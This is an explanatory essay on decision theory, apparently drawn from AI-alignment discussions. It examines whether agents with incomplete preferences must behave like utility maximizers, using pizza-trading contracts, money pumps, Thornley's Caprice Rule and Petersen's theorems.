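For example, suppose John and David start with mushroom a quarter of the time and with anchovy otherwise. They then get one offer, which is anccovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. Always accepting would reduce their chance of ending up with anchovy from ¾ to ¼. So they keep p, the probability that they trade mushroom for anchovy, at 1 and lower q, the probability that they trade anchovy for pepperoni. The change in their chance of anchovy is ¼p − ¾q, which is zero when p = 1 and q = ⅓.

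| Policy | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto both offers | ¼ | ¾ | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Always accept both | 0 | ¼ | ¾ | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Accept anchovy always, pepperoni one time in three | 0 | ¾ | ¼ | 1.5 | 2.75 |

Always accepting makes David worse off than having no contract, but the random contract makes both John and David better off. It turns ¼A + ¾C into ¼B + ¾C, and both prefer B to A. The same conclusion holds for any utilities that keep this order, so John and David don't need to compare the sizes of their gains and losses. This largely avoids Wentworth's worry about adding up utilities.

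The sizes do matter if John and David each want the best contract for themselves. With the utilities in the table and p = 1, neither is worse off for any q from ⅙ to ⅔. John prefers q = ⅔ and David prefers q = ⅙, so they still have a reason to bargain over q.

In this example, nobody trades a mushroom pizza for pepperoni. If John and David start with mushroom, they end up with anchovy, and John is worse off than if he had used his veto. As with the million dollars, both gain only if they sign before they know which pizza they will start with and can't back out afterwards. Their gain is only an average one, whereas the pizza agent would have gained its two cents for certain.

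### Preferences that aren't strongly incomplete

The other half of the argument is that a finite set of preferences without strong incompleteness can be represented by a utility function. We can show this by sorting the options into groups.

Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z. Then it can't have a preference between X and Z, because that would make its preferences strongly incomplete. We can therefore put X, Y and Z in the same group. If we sort all the options this way, the agent has no preference between options in the same group, and always has a preference between options in different groups.

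If the agent prefers one member of a group to one member of another group, it must also prefer every member of the first group to every member of the second. Suppose it prefers X to W, from another group, and let X′ be another member of X's group. If the agent preferred W to X′, then by transitivity it would prefer X to X′, but it has no preferences within the group. So it must prefer X′ to W. The same reasoning applies to the other members of W's group. We can now number the groups from worst to best and use each group's number as the utility of everything in it.

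Some gaps may remain, since the agent might refuse to swap two options in the same group. *Why Not Subagents?* still counts such an agent as a utility maximizer, because we can think of it as needing a small payment before it will trade. That seems reasonable if the payment is a penny, but not if it's $2, because the agent could then pass up large gains. If the options include money, an agent that demands any payment to swap either option for the other has strongly incomplete preferences, unless the smallest unit of money is enough to make it trade.

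The result is also only a ranking. A commenter on the post pointed out that expected-utility maximization requires other axioms, such as Independence, and Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into violations of Independence much. The argument therefore supports Completeness, more or less, but the other axioms need separate arguments.

If John and David's joint preferences do satisfy all four axioms, we can say more about their shared utility function. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy makes one member better off without making another worse off. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe a theorem of John Harsanyi's about such policies. If the members have the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. If John's weight is 1 and David's is k, the sum for each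 pizza is:

- Mushroom: 2 + k
- Anchovy: 1 + 3k
- Pepperoni: 3 + 2k

These sums give the order in the contract, with anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni, when k is between ½ and 2. The pair follows John's ranking if k is below ½ and David's if k is above 2.

### Offers that never come

The contract works only if both kinds of trade are possible. If nobody ever offers anchovy to someone with mushroom, John's promise has no effect. Any move from anchovy to pepperoni then leaves David worse off, with nothing in return. Wentworth acknowledged this case in the comments. The agent would be indifferent between completing its preferences and leaving them as they are. He suspected that many counterexamples to his argument depend on small sets of choices in which most trades have zero probability, and expected the problem to matter much less in a larger world with many opportunities to trade.

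One commenter suggested that a utility function would still fit the agent's trading policy if nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy. The function could give anchovy and mushroom the same utility and pepperoni a higher one, and it would be consistent with every trade. This is true, but only of the trades that occur. If someone did offer pepperoni for anchovy, David would veto the trade even though the function ranks pepperoni higher.

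Zero probabilities are normal for Wentworth's traveller, whose preferences are strongly incomplete once we split the cities by route. The traveller prefers New York (from Washington) to Boston (from Washington), and has no preference between either and New York (from Philadelphia). But a traveller who has come through Washington can't exchange that for having come through Philadelphia, so no contract about such trades could help, and the traveller loses nothing by having no preference between the routes.

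The traveller can miss a sure gain if people trade tickets before he leaves home. If one person offers him $5 to switch from the Washington train to the Philadelphia train, and another offers $5 to switch back, he misses $10 by refusing both. Nobody can make such a swap once the journey is over, whereas an agent trading pizza toppings can swap them at any time. So how much a path-dependent agent misses depends on whether it can trade between the states that it distinguishes by their history.

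Another commenter argued that the contract also fails when choices are irreversible. In their example, John would rather be free than in prison, and in prison rather than dead. David simply wants to live, and neither will die for the other. Consider these three situations:

- A: John is in prison and David is dead.
- B: John is free and David is dead.
- C: John is dead and David is alive.

B is better than A, and neither A nor B is comparable with C. But the contract would require a move from C to B, which would mean bringing John back to life.

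The replies again attributed this to zero probability. The contract fails because one of the two necessary moves can't happen, but not every irreversible choice rules out a necessary move. In the worked example, John and David never have to reverse a trade, so the contract would work just as well if every trade were final. Someone else proposed trading in advance, using "John dies tomorrow" instead of "John is dead". This works only if they can make the deal before the outcome is fixed. Even then, if John and David are stranded on an island and a boat can take only one of them, they may fight over the place instead of bargaining.

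A pizza can also be valuable for what it can be traded for. If many vegetarians want to trade sausage for mushroom, John and David should be happy to trade down to mushroom. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests replacing each pizza's utility with its instrumental value, meaning the utility a member can expect in the long run from having it now. These values change over time, because mushroom becomes less useful as the chances to trade it run out. They also change when John and David learn how many vegetarians there are. A fixed ranking of pizzas is not enough, so they have to commit to a policy for what to do at each time and with each new piece of information.

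Without this change, John and David are oddly inconsistent, because they think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell note that this could make sense if a designer, evolution, or a training process set a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance.

### When John and David disagree about the odds

So far John and David have both put the chance of starting with mushroom at ¼. Suppose instead that John puts it at ¾, while David still puts it at ¼. Each now expects to make most of the sacrifices. John thinks they will usually start with mushroom and he will have to accept anchovy, while David thinks they will usually start with anchovy and he will have to accept pepperoni.

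With the utilities in the table, David won't sign unless q ≤ ⅔p, and John won't sign unless q ≥ 1½p. Only p = q = 0 satisfies both conditions, which means no contract.

*Why Not Subagents?* suggests that bets or insurance might solve this problem. Suppose each unit of utility is worth $1 to both John and David. They agree to accept both offers, and whoever benefits pays the other $1.50. If they start with mushroom, David gains 2 units and pays $1.50, while John loses 1 unit and receives $1.50. If they start with anchovy, the roles reverse. Each comes out 50 cents ahead either way, so their disagreement about the odds doesn't matter. In Soares's example, Alice's spare pepper serves the same purpose as the $1.50 payment.

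If the members can't pay each other, the best policy may be path-dependent. Critch and Russell prove that Harsanyi's theorem fails when the members have different prior beliefs, and that a Pareto-optimal policy must then give more weight over time to the members whose beliefs better predict what the agent observes. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives the rule for a machine that acts for two players. The machine evaluates each player's utility using that player's own beliefs, and multiplies the player's weight by a factor proportional to how well those beliefs predicted the machine's inputs.

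In the pizza example, John and David begin with equal weights. John gave a probability of ¾ to the pair starting with mushroom, and David gave it ¼. If the pair does start with mushroom, the rule changes John's and David's weights to 3 to 1. If the pair starts with anchovy, the weights become 1 to 3.

| Start | Value of keeping the pizza | Value of accepting the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 | Anchovy: 3×1 + 1×3 = 6 |
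| Anchovy | 1×1 + 3×3 = 10 | Pepperoni: 1×3 + 3×2 = 9 |

The policy refuses both offers. Like the pizza agent, it prefers whichever of mushroom and anchovy it starts with. Yet no other policy is better for one member without being worse for the other, judged by their own beliefs. The policy maximizes a utility function over complete histories, but not one over pizzas. So even a group that bargains perfectly can end up with path-dependent preferences if its members begin with different beliefs and can't compensate each other.

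### Contracts cost something

Other objections concern whether John and David will sign a contract that would benefit both. Drawing it up may cost more than it's worth. Some members may also dislike the process, for instance because it leaves their dinner to chance, and so prefer to keep the gaps.

Private information can prevent a deal even when contracts are free. Suppose Alice has a pepper that Bob might want, and neither knows what it's worth to the other. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no way of arranging the sale can guarantee a trade whenever both could benefit, unless one of them sometimes trades at a loss. Say each values the pepper at anything from $0 to $1, with all values equally likely. Bob values it more than Alice half the time. If they use a fixed price of 50 cents, they trade only when Bob values the pepper at more than that and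 Alice at less, which happens a quarter of the time. If they haggle instead, both have a reason to misstate how much they value it.

The random contract is less vulnerable to lying than the sale of a pepper. As long as it leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged, John can't get a better deal by exaggerating how much he hates anchovy, because the contract doesn't depend on how strongly he feels. But he can still refuse that contract and hold out for a q of ⅔, claiming that anything lower isn't worth it to him. A commenter wondered whether contracts that reveal private information only under certain conditions could avoid the theorem, but expected these to be expensive as well.

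People also leave gaps in contracts that they could easily fill. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) argue that transaction costs and limited rationality can't fully explain this, since contracts often leave out situations that the parties could foresee and describe. Their explanation is that a clause about one event reduces arguments if that event happens, but also becomes a reference point in negotiations about everything else. If David agrees to give up anchovy one time in three, John may treat this as the fair rate when they discuss olives, so David may prefer to leave anchovy out of the contract.

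These costs matter most for groups such as markets. *Why Not Subagents?* challenges economists, most of whom, it says, deny that real markets have a representative agent. If they're right, a third party could arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains, so the paper asks why these economists haven't become rich by doing so. One answer is that the contracts would cost more than they would bring in. A market could then keep refusing trades in both directions without anyone being able to profit from it.

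### One improvement or complete preferences?

*Why Not Subagents?* claims that whenever preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract improves on them, and that a system will therefore end up as a utility maximizer. The random contract supports the first claim, given shared beliefs and the right opportunities to trade, but the second claim needs different support.

A commenter tested the second with a case in which offers to trade A for C arrive at an average rate of 1, and offers to trade C for B at a rate of 3. The contract sets p = 1 and q = ⅓. Suppose the agent has A and gets one offer of each kind, in that order. It always accepts C but then accepts B only a third of the time, so it fails to get from A to B two times in three. The commenter concluded that the contract isn't guaranteed to remove strong incompleteness.

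Wentworth replied that the contract was only meant to show that an improvement exists, not to be the best one available. It follows that a strategy that can't be improved can't have strongly incomplete preferences.

He could have said more in defence of the contract. An agent that stops at C hasn't ended up with something worse than it could have had, because it never preferred B to C. Without the contract it would have kept A, even though it prefers B to A. Since p = 1, the contract always adds a preference for C over A. The agent then prefers both B and C to A, so its preferences among the three are no longer strongly incomplete, whether or not the random draw also adds a preference for B over C.

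The same reasoning suggests that a system with a finite set of options could remove all its strong incompleteness by signing one contract after another. Each contract sets p or q to 1, which adds at least one preference, and there are only finitely many pairs of options. But the system could stop early if some trade never comes up, if the members disagree about the odds, or if the next contract's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

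Wentworth and Lorell's own argument for the second claim is that a system with strongly incomplete preferences has an incentive to change them, so only preferences without strong incompleteness are stable. They assume that the system can make any contract and that the set of possible contracts is compact. Roughly, compactness means that a series of ever better contracts can't approach a best one that is itself unavailable. These assumptions leave only a bargaining problem, and they accept that the system could end up with a dominated result if bargaining breaks down.

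A single agent doesn't have to bargain with anyone, but it must be able to commit itself to future choices and have a reason to prefer that commitment to what it would otherwise have done. It has such a reason if it would otherwise always keep its current option. Elliott Thornley, the philosopher whose work on incomplete preferences prompted *Why Not Subagents?*, replies that an agent that plans ahead can get the same gains by using a different choice rule, without completing its preferences.

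## Can an agent avoid dominated choices and keep its preferences incomplete?

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid every dominated strategy it can foresee if it compares whole plans and keeps track of what it has given up. Thornley argued this in 2023, and Sami Petersen later proved a more general version. Their critics mostly accept that such an agent avoids dominated strategies, but doubt that it behaves differently from a utility maximizer.

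### Why the usual theorems don't settle it

Thornley's starting point was that there are no coherence theorems. He meant that no theorem shows an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Writers on AI have cited several results as if they showed this:

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms | Dominated strategies |
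| Savage's theorem | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another representation theorem | Dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can sell an agent bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability or it updates them in a non-standard way | Any constraint on preferences |
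| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a chance | A reason to have complete preferences, which it assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects dominated strategies with expected utility. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to the pizza agent.

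Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, which tried to show that agents without vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility. Omohundro left out Completeness, and so treated any preferences without cycles as a full ranking. The pizza agent's preferences have no cycles but aren't a full ranking.

A commenter replied with a short theorem about an agent that sets a price for every move between possible worlds. If no loop of moves has prices that add up to more than zero, then the moves with positive prices never form a cycle. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The clinging agent, which demands $2 to swap toppings in either direction, meets the theorem's condition and still has no utility function over toppings.

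Thornley and the commenter eventually agreed on the mathematics. The commenter thought it unfair to expect an English summary of a theorem to list every assumption, but Thornley thought this assumption was too important to leave out. He seems right about its importance, since Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms also assume Completeness, and so don't apply if it fails.

### Losing a dollar and missing a dollar

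Thornley illustrates a preferential gap with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg, or taking one away, doesn't settle the choice. Let A be the egg, B the album, A⁺ the egg plus a dollar, and A⁻ the egg minus a dollar.

In the souring pump, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the agent starts with A. Someone offers to swap A for B, and then B for A⁻. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, but if it makes both, it ends up with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

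In the sweetening pump, the agent also starts with A and can swap it for B, but the next offer is to swap B for A⁺. If it refuses the first offer, it keeps A when it could have had A⁺.

Wentworth's original policy, trading only for something strictly better, avoids the loss in the souring pump but misses the gain in the sweetening pump. A policy of trading whenever there is a gap would reach the second offer in both pumps. It would then need some way to treat A⁻ and A⁺ differently, even though the agent has no preference between B and either of them.

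Thornley's main objection to the souring pump is that it doesn't force the agent to lose anything, because the agent could refuse either trade without acting against a preference. Gustafsson has a version that is meant to force the loss. It relies on a principle of precaution, which is roughly to avoid a later choice that could leave you worse off and can't leave you better off. But an agent that controls its later choice can plan to take the harmless option. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

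### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley proposes that the agent never settle on an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the souring pump, an agent that swaps A for B has turned down A, so it later refuses A⁻ and keeps B.

This would be a poor defence if the rule sometimes made the agent choose against its own preferences. Thornley argues that it never does if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A to reach a choice between two other options, C and D:

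1. Because the agent knows what is coming, it turns down A only if at least one of C and D is no worse than A. Otherwise it would have kept A.
2. Suppose the rule does force it to choose against a preference. Then C is worse than A, so the rule excludes C and leaves D, but the agent prefers C to D.
3. By transitivity, D is also worse than A. Both options are now worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

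The same reasoning works with more options. If the agent doesn't know which trades are coming, it may still end up with something worse than it could have had, but Thornley attributes this to the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

The rule makes the agent's choices path-dependent. If the agent gave up the egg for the album, it must refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, but it may accept that trade if it started with the album. The album, the offer and the incomplete ranking are the same in both cases, and only the agent's past differs. Whether an option that is no longer available can reasonably affect a choice is a separate dispute, about decision-tree separability.

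One commenter worried about how much memory such rules require, but the agent needs to remember only the rejected options that aren't worse than any other rejected option. If it turned down both A and A⁻, for example, it can forget A⁻, because anything worse than A⁻ is also worse than A.

### The Caprice Rule

Remembering rejected options doesn't help in the sweetening pump, where the agent has to look ahead. Thornley's Caprice Rule, named after a similar rule by Brian Weatherson, works in both pumps. It uses the committee representation but compares whole sequences of trades instead of one trade at a time. The agent excludes a sequence if another available sequence leads to a result that is at least as good according to each of the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. It may choose any remaining sequence.

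In the sweetening pump, this rules out keeping A, because trading twice leads to A⁺. The agent makes the first trade and may then stop at B or trade again for A⁺.

The rule also applies to the pizza agent that missed out on two cents by refusing to swap mushroom for pepperoni and back. The agent can end up with mushroom alone, pepperoni plus one cent, or mushroom plus two cents. The rule excludes only mushroom alone, so the agent accepts the first offer and can then accept or refuse the second. It still has no preference between the toppings.

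*Why Not Subagents?* assumed that the agent vetoes each trade separately without looking ahead. Thornley answers that an agent following the Caprice Rule already gets the gains it can foresee, so committing to fill the gaps in its preferences would add nothing.

An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss some gains. Thornley argues that it has no reason to change its preferences, because it doesn't know that it has missed anything. He accepts that a designer or a training process that does look ahead could change them instead, but points out that filling the gaps in the agent's preferences won't always help.

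Suppose a short-sighted agent will face one of two equally likely sweetening pumps. In the first, choosing A means missing A⁺, and in the second, choosing B means missing B⁺. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing out is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ for any p, so a designer gains nothing by making it always choose A or always choose B. If the first pump had a probability of 0.6, making the agent always choose B would reduce its chance of missing out to 0.4, but only an agent that looks ahead can reduce it to zero.

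### When the agent doesn't know which trades will come

Wentworth replied that looking ahead isn't enough, because the agent also has to know which trades will be available. When someone offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they don't know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni for the anchovy. Wentworth thought small decision trees with known offers were a poor model of real environments, and that Thornley's rule mostly relied on this simplification.

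Thornley extended the rule by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the agent has A and can swap it for B, and there is a 50% chance that it will then be able to swap B for A⁺. The agent predicts that it would accept the second offer with probability p. Choosing B now gives it A⁺ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. It compares this lottery with A and chooses whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, Thornley says that neither choice is dominated. The same method works for larger decision trees, where the agent starts from the last choices and works backwards.

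This argument holds even if the agent's model of the future is mistaken. The agent never chooses something worse than an option it knows about, and it has no reason to change its preferences because of an option it doesn't know about.

The extension also applies to a single agent that has both John's and David's utility functions and faces the same offers without a contract. Under both functions, a policy of always accepting anchovy and accepting pepperoni one time in three has higher average utility than refusing both offers. The Caprice Rule therefore forbids refusing both if the agent plans before it knows which pizza it will start with.

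Once the agent has mushroom, it has no preference between keeping it and swapping it for anchovy, so it can swap as planned without acting against a preference. But it hasn't turned anything down yet, so nothing in its situation leads it to swap, and it has to remember the plan.

### What counts as dominated when options can't be compared

Another commenter thought that Thornley's extension still allowed dominated strategies. An agent that holds A can keep it, or it can plan to swap A for B and then accept A⁺ if offered. If the second offer comes, the plan gives the agent A⁺ instead of A. If it doesn't, the agent ends up with B, and it has no preference between A and B, so the plan is never worse than keeping A and is sometimes better.

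Thornley's answer was an agent that cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. One of its utility functions gives love a weight of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6, with the rest of the weight on money. The agent prefers one option to another only if the first has higher utility under both functions.

| Option | Love | Money | Score with love at 0.4 | Score with love at 0.6 |
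|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A⁺ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% chance of A⁺, otherwise B | 9 | 1.1 | 4.26 | 5.84 |
| 50% chance of A⁺, otherwise B | 5 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |

Thornley uses the 10% lottery, which the agent faces if it would accept A⁺ one time in five. A is better than this lottery by one function and worse by the other, so the agent has no preference between A and the lottery. (His comment misprints the money score as 0.11, but this doesn't affect the result.)

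The commenter planned to accept A⁺ whenever possible, which gives the 50% lottery. The agent has no preference between the lottery and A either. By the function that weights money more, the agent gains 0.6 if the second offer comes and loses 2 if it doesn't. The commenter treated the second case as a tie, but switching between two options with a preferential gap can still leave an agent worse off by one of its own standards.

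Treating gaps as ties also leads to cycles, as Francis and Gustafsson show with three gambles. Each has three equally likely results, and the agent has a gap between B and both versions of A:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A⁺ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A⁺ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A⁺ |

The agent prefers G₁'s outcome to G₂'s in state 1 and has no preference between their outcomes in the other two states. By the commenter's standard, it should prefer G₁ to G₂ and, by the same reasoning, G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. Yet all three gambles give it the same chances of A⁺, A and B.

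Thornley therefore counts a strategy as dominated only if the agent strictly prefers another available lottery to the one the strategy leads to. He expects capable agents to avoid a gamble when another is at least as good in every state and better in some, as long as gaps don't count as "at least as good".

### Should you take the sugar?

Comparing gambles state by state causes a different problem in a kind of case that Caspar Hare described in 2010, known as opaque sweetening. We toss a fair coin, and the agent chooses between these gambles:

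| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No sweetening | A | B |
| Flipped sweetening | B⁺ | A⁺ |

The agent has preference gaps between A and B⁺ and between B and A⁺, so however the coin lands, it won't prefer the prize from flipped sweetening. But flipped sweetening offers improved versions of the same prizes with the same probabilities, so the agent should prefer it if only the prizes and their probabilities matter. Francis and Gustafsson call this principle Stochastic Dominance and defend it against the view that the agent may choose by comparing the prizes in each state.

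One argument for that view is that the agent may defer to its fully informed self, who will know how the coin landed and won't prefer flipped sweetening. Francis and Gustafsson reply that an agent can't always defer in this way. Suppose one gamble gives A⁺ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A⁺ on tails. After the toss, the agent will certainly prefer one gamble's result to the other's, but before the toss it should be indifferent between the gambles.

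They also explain why a gap in every state needn't mean a gap overall. Imagine choosing between a better-paid career as a lawyer and a more fulfilling one as a poet. Under No sweetening, you become a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. Flipped sweetening swaps the careers and adds a dollar of salary either way, so the expected fulfilment is the same and the expected pay is a dollar higher. The gap in each state arises because one option pays better and the other is more fulfilling, but these differences cancel out across the two states.

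Their direct argument uses the Sure-Thing Principle, which tells the agent to ignore any state in which two gambles give the same result. They call an agent coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if it doesn't care which of them goes with heads and which with tails. With three equally likely states, we can show that this relation is transitive:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
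| G₁ | X | Z | Y |
| G₂ | Y | Z | X |
| G₃ | Z | Y | X |
| G₄ | Z | X | Y |

Suppose the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z. G₁ and G₂ have the same result in state 2 and differ only by swapping X and Y in the other states, so the agent is indifferent between them. By the same reasoning, it is indifferent between G₂ and G₃, and between G₃ and G₄. By transitivity, it is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. G₁ and G₄ have the same result in state 3 and differ only by swapping X and Z in the other states, so the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

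For example, X could be an apple, Y poison, and Z an orange. Few people would care whether they get the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the reverse, and the same is true of the orange and the poison. Anyone who is indifferent in both cases must also be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if they can't compare the two fruits. They can therefore swap "apple on heads, orange on tails" for "orange on heads, apple on tails" without loss, and adding sweetening then makes the gamble better in every state.

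The argument doesn't work for people who make Allais's choices, because they reject the Sure-Thing Principle. But it does work for an agent that follows the Caprice Rule, which averages each utility function separately. In Thornley's example, if flipped sweetening adds one unit of money to either prize, it scores 5.6 on one utility function and 5.4 on the other, while no sweetening scores 5 on both. The agent therefore prefers flipped sweetening.

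### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's proof assumes the agent knows which trades are coming. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen works with finite decision trees that can include chance events, and assumes Suzumura consistency instead of full transitivity.

He begins with Bradley's Strong Maximality. Under this rule, an agent crosses out every option that is worse than another, then anything it considers equal to an option it has already crossed out. In Bradley's example, a teacher crosses out Bob because Ann is better, then Carol because she is equal to Bob, which leaves Ann.

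Under Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent takes the plans that currently pass Bradley's test and drops any that was less choiceworthy than another of them at an earlier point. In the souring pump, both the album and the egg minus a dollar pass Bradley's test once the agent has given up the egg. But when the egg was still available, the album passed and the egg minus a dollar failed, so the agent keeps the album. Like Thornley's rule, the extra test applies only when the agent has no preference between the remaining options, so the agent never has to choose against a preference.

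The six main propositions cover different ways of planning. A naive agent picks a plan that looks acceptable from its current position, and plans again at each step. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them. When several options tie, it solves the problem once for each option and compares the solutions.

| Proposition | Type of agent and rule | Conditions | Result |
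|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short-sighted, Strong Maximality | No uncertainty | Its preferences never force it into a sure loss |
| 2 | Naive, Dynamic Strong Maximality | No uncertainty | Acceptable plans stay acceptable, and it never follows a dominated one |
| 3 | Naive, Dynamic Strong Maximality | The chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards | Acceptable plans stay acceptable |
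| 4 | Sophisticated, Strong Maximality | Ties handled as above | It may still accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain |
| 5 | Sophisticated, Dynamic Strong Maximality | No uncertainty | It reaches an outcome that passes Bradley's test for the whole tree |
| 6 | Sophisticated, Dynamic Strong Maximality | Chances may depend on later plans | Acceptable plans stay acceptable |

Proposition 4 shows why the extra test is needed. Reasoning backwards compares only the options at each step, and an option can look acceptable because the one that beats it is in another part of the tree. Proposition 6 covers cases where, for example, someone predicts what the agent will do and arranges events accordingly. A resolute agent, which picks a plan and carries it out, avoids dominated plans by construction.

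The propositions about uncertainty also assume that the agent's preferences between plans don't change as it moves through the tree. They therefore apply to an agent with a fixed, incomplete ranking, but not to the traveller whose ranking of the same complete journeys changes after the stop in Philadelphia. A rule for handling gaps in a ranking can't make the traveller's earlier and later rankings agree.

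### Does behaviour drift towards complete preferences?

A commenter suggested that the Caprice Rule gradually completes an agent's preferences. Each arbitrary choice rules out some later ones, so the agent might end up behaving as though its preferences were complete. Thornley accepted that this could happen after a wide enough range of choices, but thought it might take a very long time or never happen. Petersen calls this process trammelling and tries to put a limit on it.

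Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows the whole tree. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But this doesn't show that it prefers hay to water, since it could just as well have gone the other way.

The argument doesn't work if the agent later discovers choices it hadn't considered. If those choices lead only to outcomes it already knew about, there is still no trammelling, as Petersen proves for trees without chance events. But new outcomes can cause trammelling. Suppose the agent chooses the album over the egg, expecting no further choices, and is then offered the egg minus a dollar. It has a gap between this and the album, but because it has already turned down the egg, it will refuse the offer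 every time, and an observer would think it preferred the album.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves a limit on how far this can go. It sorts outcomes into groups so that the agent can compare two outcomes exactly when they are in the same group. If preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, the best outcomes in each group remain open whatever new choices appear. So the agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are groups.

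The guarantee covers only outcomes that nothing beats, which excludes the egg minus a dollar. The grouping also requires comparability to be transitive, and with ordinary gaps it isn't. The agent can compare the egg with the egg plus a million dollars, and presumably the egg plus a million dollars with the album, but it can't compare the egg with the album. The bound applies to gaps that no amount of sweetening can close. Thornley's proposal for keeping AI systems willing to shut down can use such gaps, but the love-and-money agent doesn't have them.

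### Has the plan already completed the preferences?

Wentworth objected that Petersen had moved the trammelling to the start. As he understood it, an agent using Dynamic Strong Maximality picks one of several acceptable plans and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan, even if it didn't know in advance which preferences it would adopt.

An example adapted from Petersen helps show how much of this is right. On Monday the agent can have mushroom pizza, or pepperoni pizza and a penny. On Tuesday it can have mushroom and a penny, or pepperoni. It cares only about the total it gets over the two days. It won't choose mushroom on Monday and pepperoni on Tuesday, because the reverse order gives it the same two pizzas plus two pennies. It may make any other pair of choices, including pepperoni both days or mushroom both days.

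If the agent has pepperoni both days, someone who simply likes pepperoni more would have done the same. An agent indifferent between the toppings would take both pennies instead. Suppose the agent then faces the same offers the next week and has mushroom both days. No single utility function over toppings and pennies fits both weeks, because the first week's choices require pepperoni to be at least as good as mushroom and a penny, and the second week's require mushroom to be at least as good as pepperoni and a penny.

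But an agent that planned both weeks together wouldn't do this, because it would end up with two pizzas of each kind and two pennies, when taking the penny every day would give it the same pizzas and four pennies. The further ahead the agent plans, the fewer inconsistent patterns its rule allows.

The reason is Harsanyi's theorem, which came up earlier in the discussion of John and David's contract. Under the Caprice Rule, each of the agent's utility functions is like a member of a group whose members all share the agent's beliefs. If the agent can also randomize between plans, any plan that no other plan dominates maximizes some weighted sum of those functions. So if a single plan covers everything the agent will do, Wentworth is right that some utility maximizer would have done the same.

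Petersen replied that this doesn't tell us what the agent would do if it faced the choice again. If it picks B from A, A⁺ and B today, it may still pick A⁺ tomorrow, so we would be wrong to conclude that it prefers B. This is a good reason not to treat a plan as evidence of complete preferences. But tomorrow's choice has to be outside today's plan. Otherwise the rule may exclude the switch, as it does with the pizzas. The incompleteness shows up in choices the agent didn't foresee, and in the plans it could have followed but didn't.

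Another participant argued that a commitment can't improve the agent's plan because the plan already includes whatever the commitment would achieve. Petersen answered that his bounds always leave some options that the agent can choose between freely, or switch back and forth between, and that this doesn't look like the result of a bargain between subagents. Wentworth wanted a more specific kind of agent, one that repeatedly refuses to spend resources on moving in either direction across the gap. The theorems about dominated strategies don't show that an agent will do this.

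### Would a complete agent be simpler?

Another objection is that anyone who can build an agent with incomplete preferences and a rule for handling the gaps could as easily build an equally capable one with complete preferences. In Thornley's example, we could give love a fixed weight of 0.5. The new agent would have one utility function instead of two and wouldn't need to remember what it had turned down. Its plans would be acceptable to the old agent, since a plan that maximizes the average of the two functions can't be dominated.

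This seems right about how well the two agents do, although to decide which is simpler, we also have to count the work of choosing the weight. But the complete agent does no better by the incomplete agent's preferences, so the comparison gives the incomplete agent no reason to change.

It doesn't give the agent a reason to stay the same either, which Thornley calls a serious limitation. Agents usually want to keep their preferences because new ones would lead them to make choices they now disprefer. Filling a gap in an agent's preferences needn't do that. If the agent has no preference between two options and comes to prefer the first, it will choose an option that was already acceptable to it. Thornley mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that such agents will often want to keep their gaps because filling them affects choices between other options, but the short version of the argument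 didn't convince him. If the argument fails, an agent with gaps might let someone fill them in exchange for a penny.

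## Should options already passed up count in a present choice?

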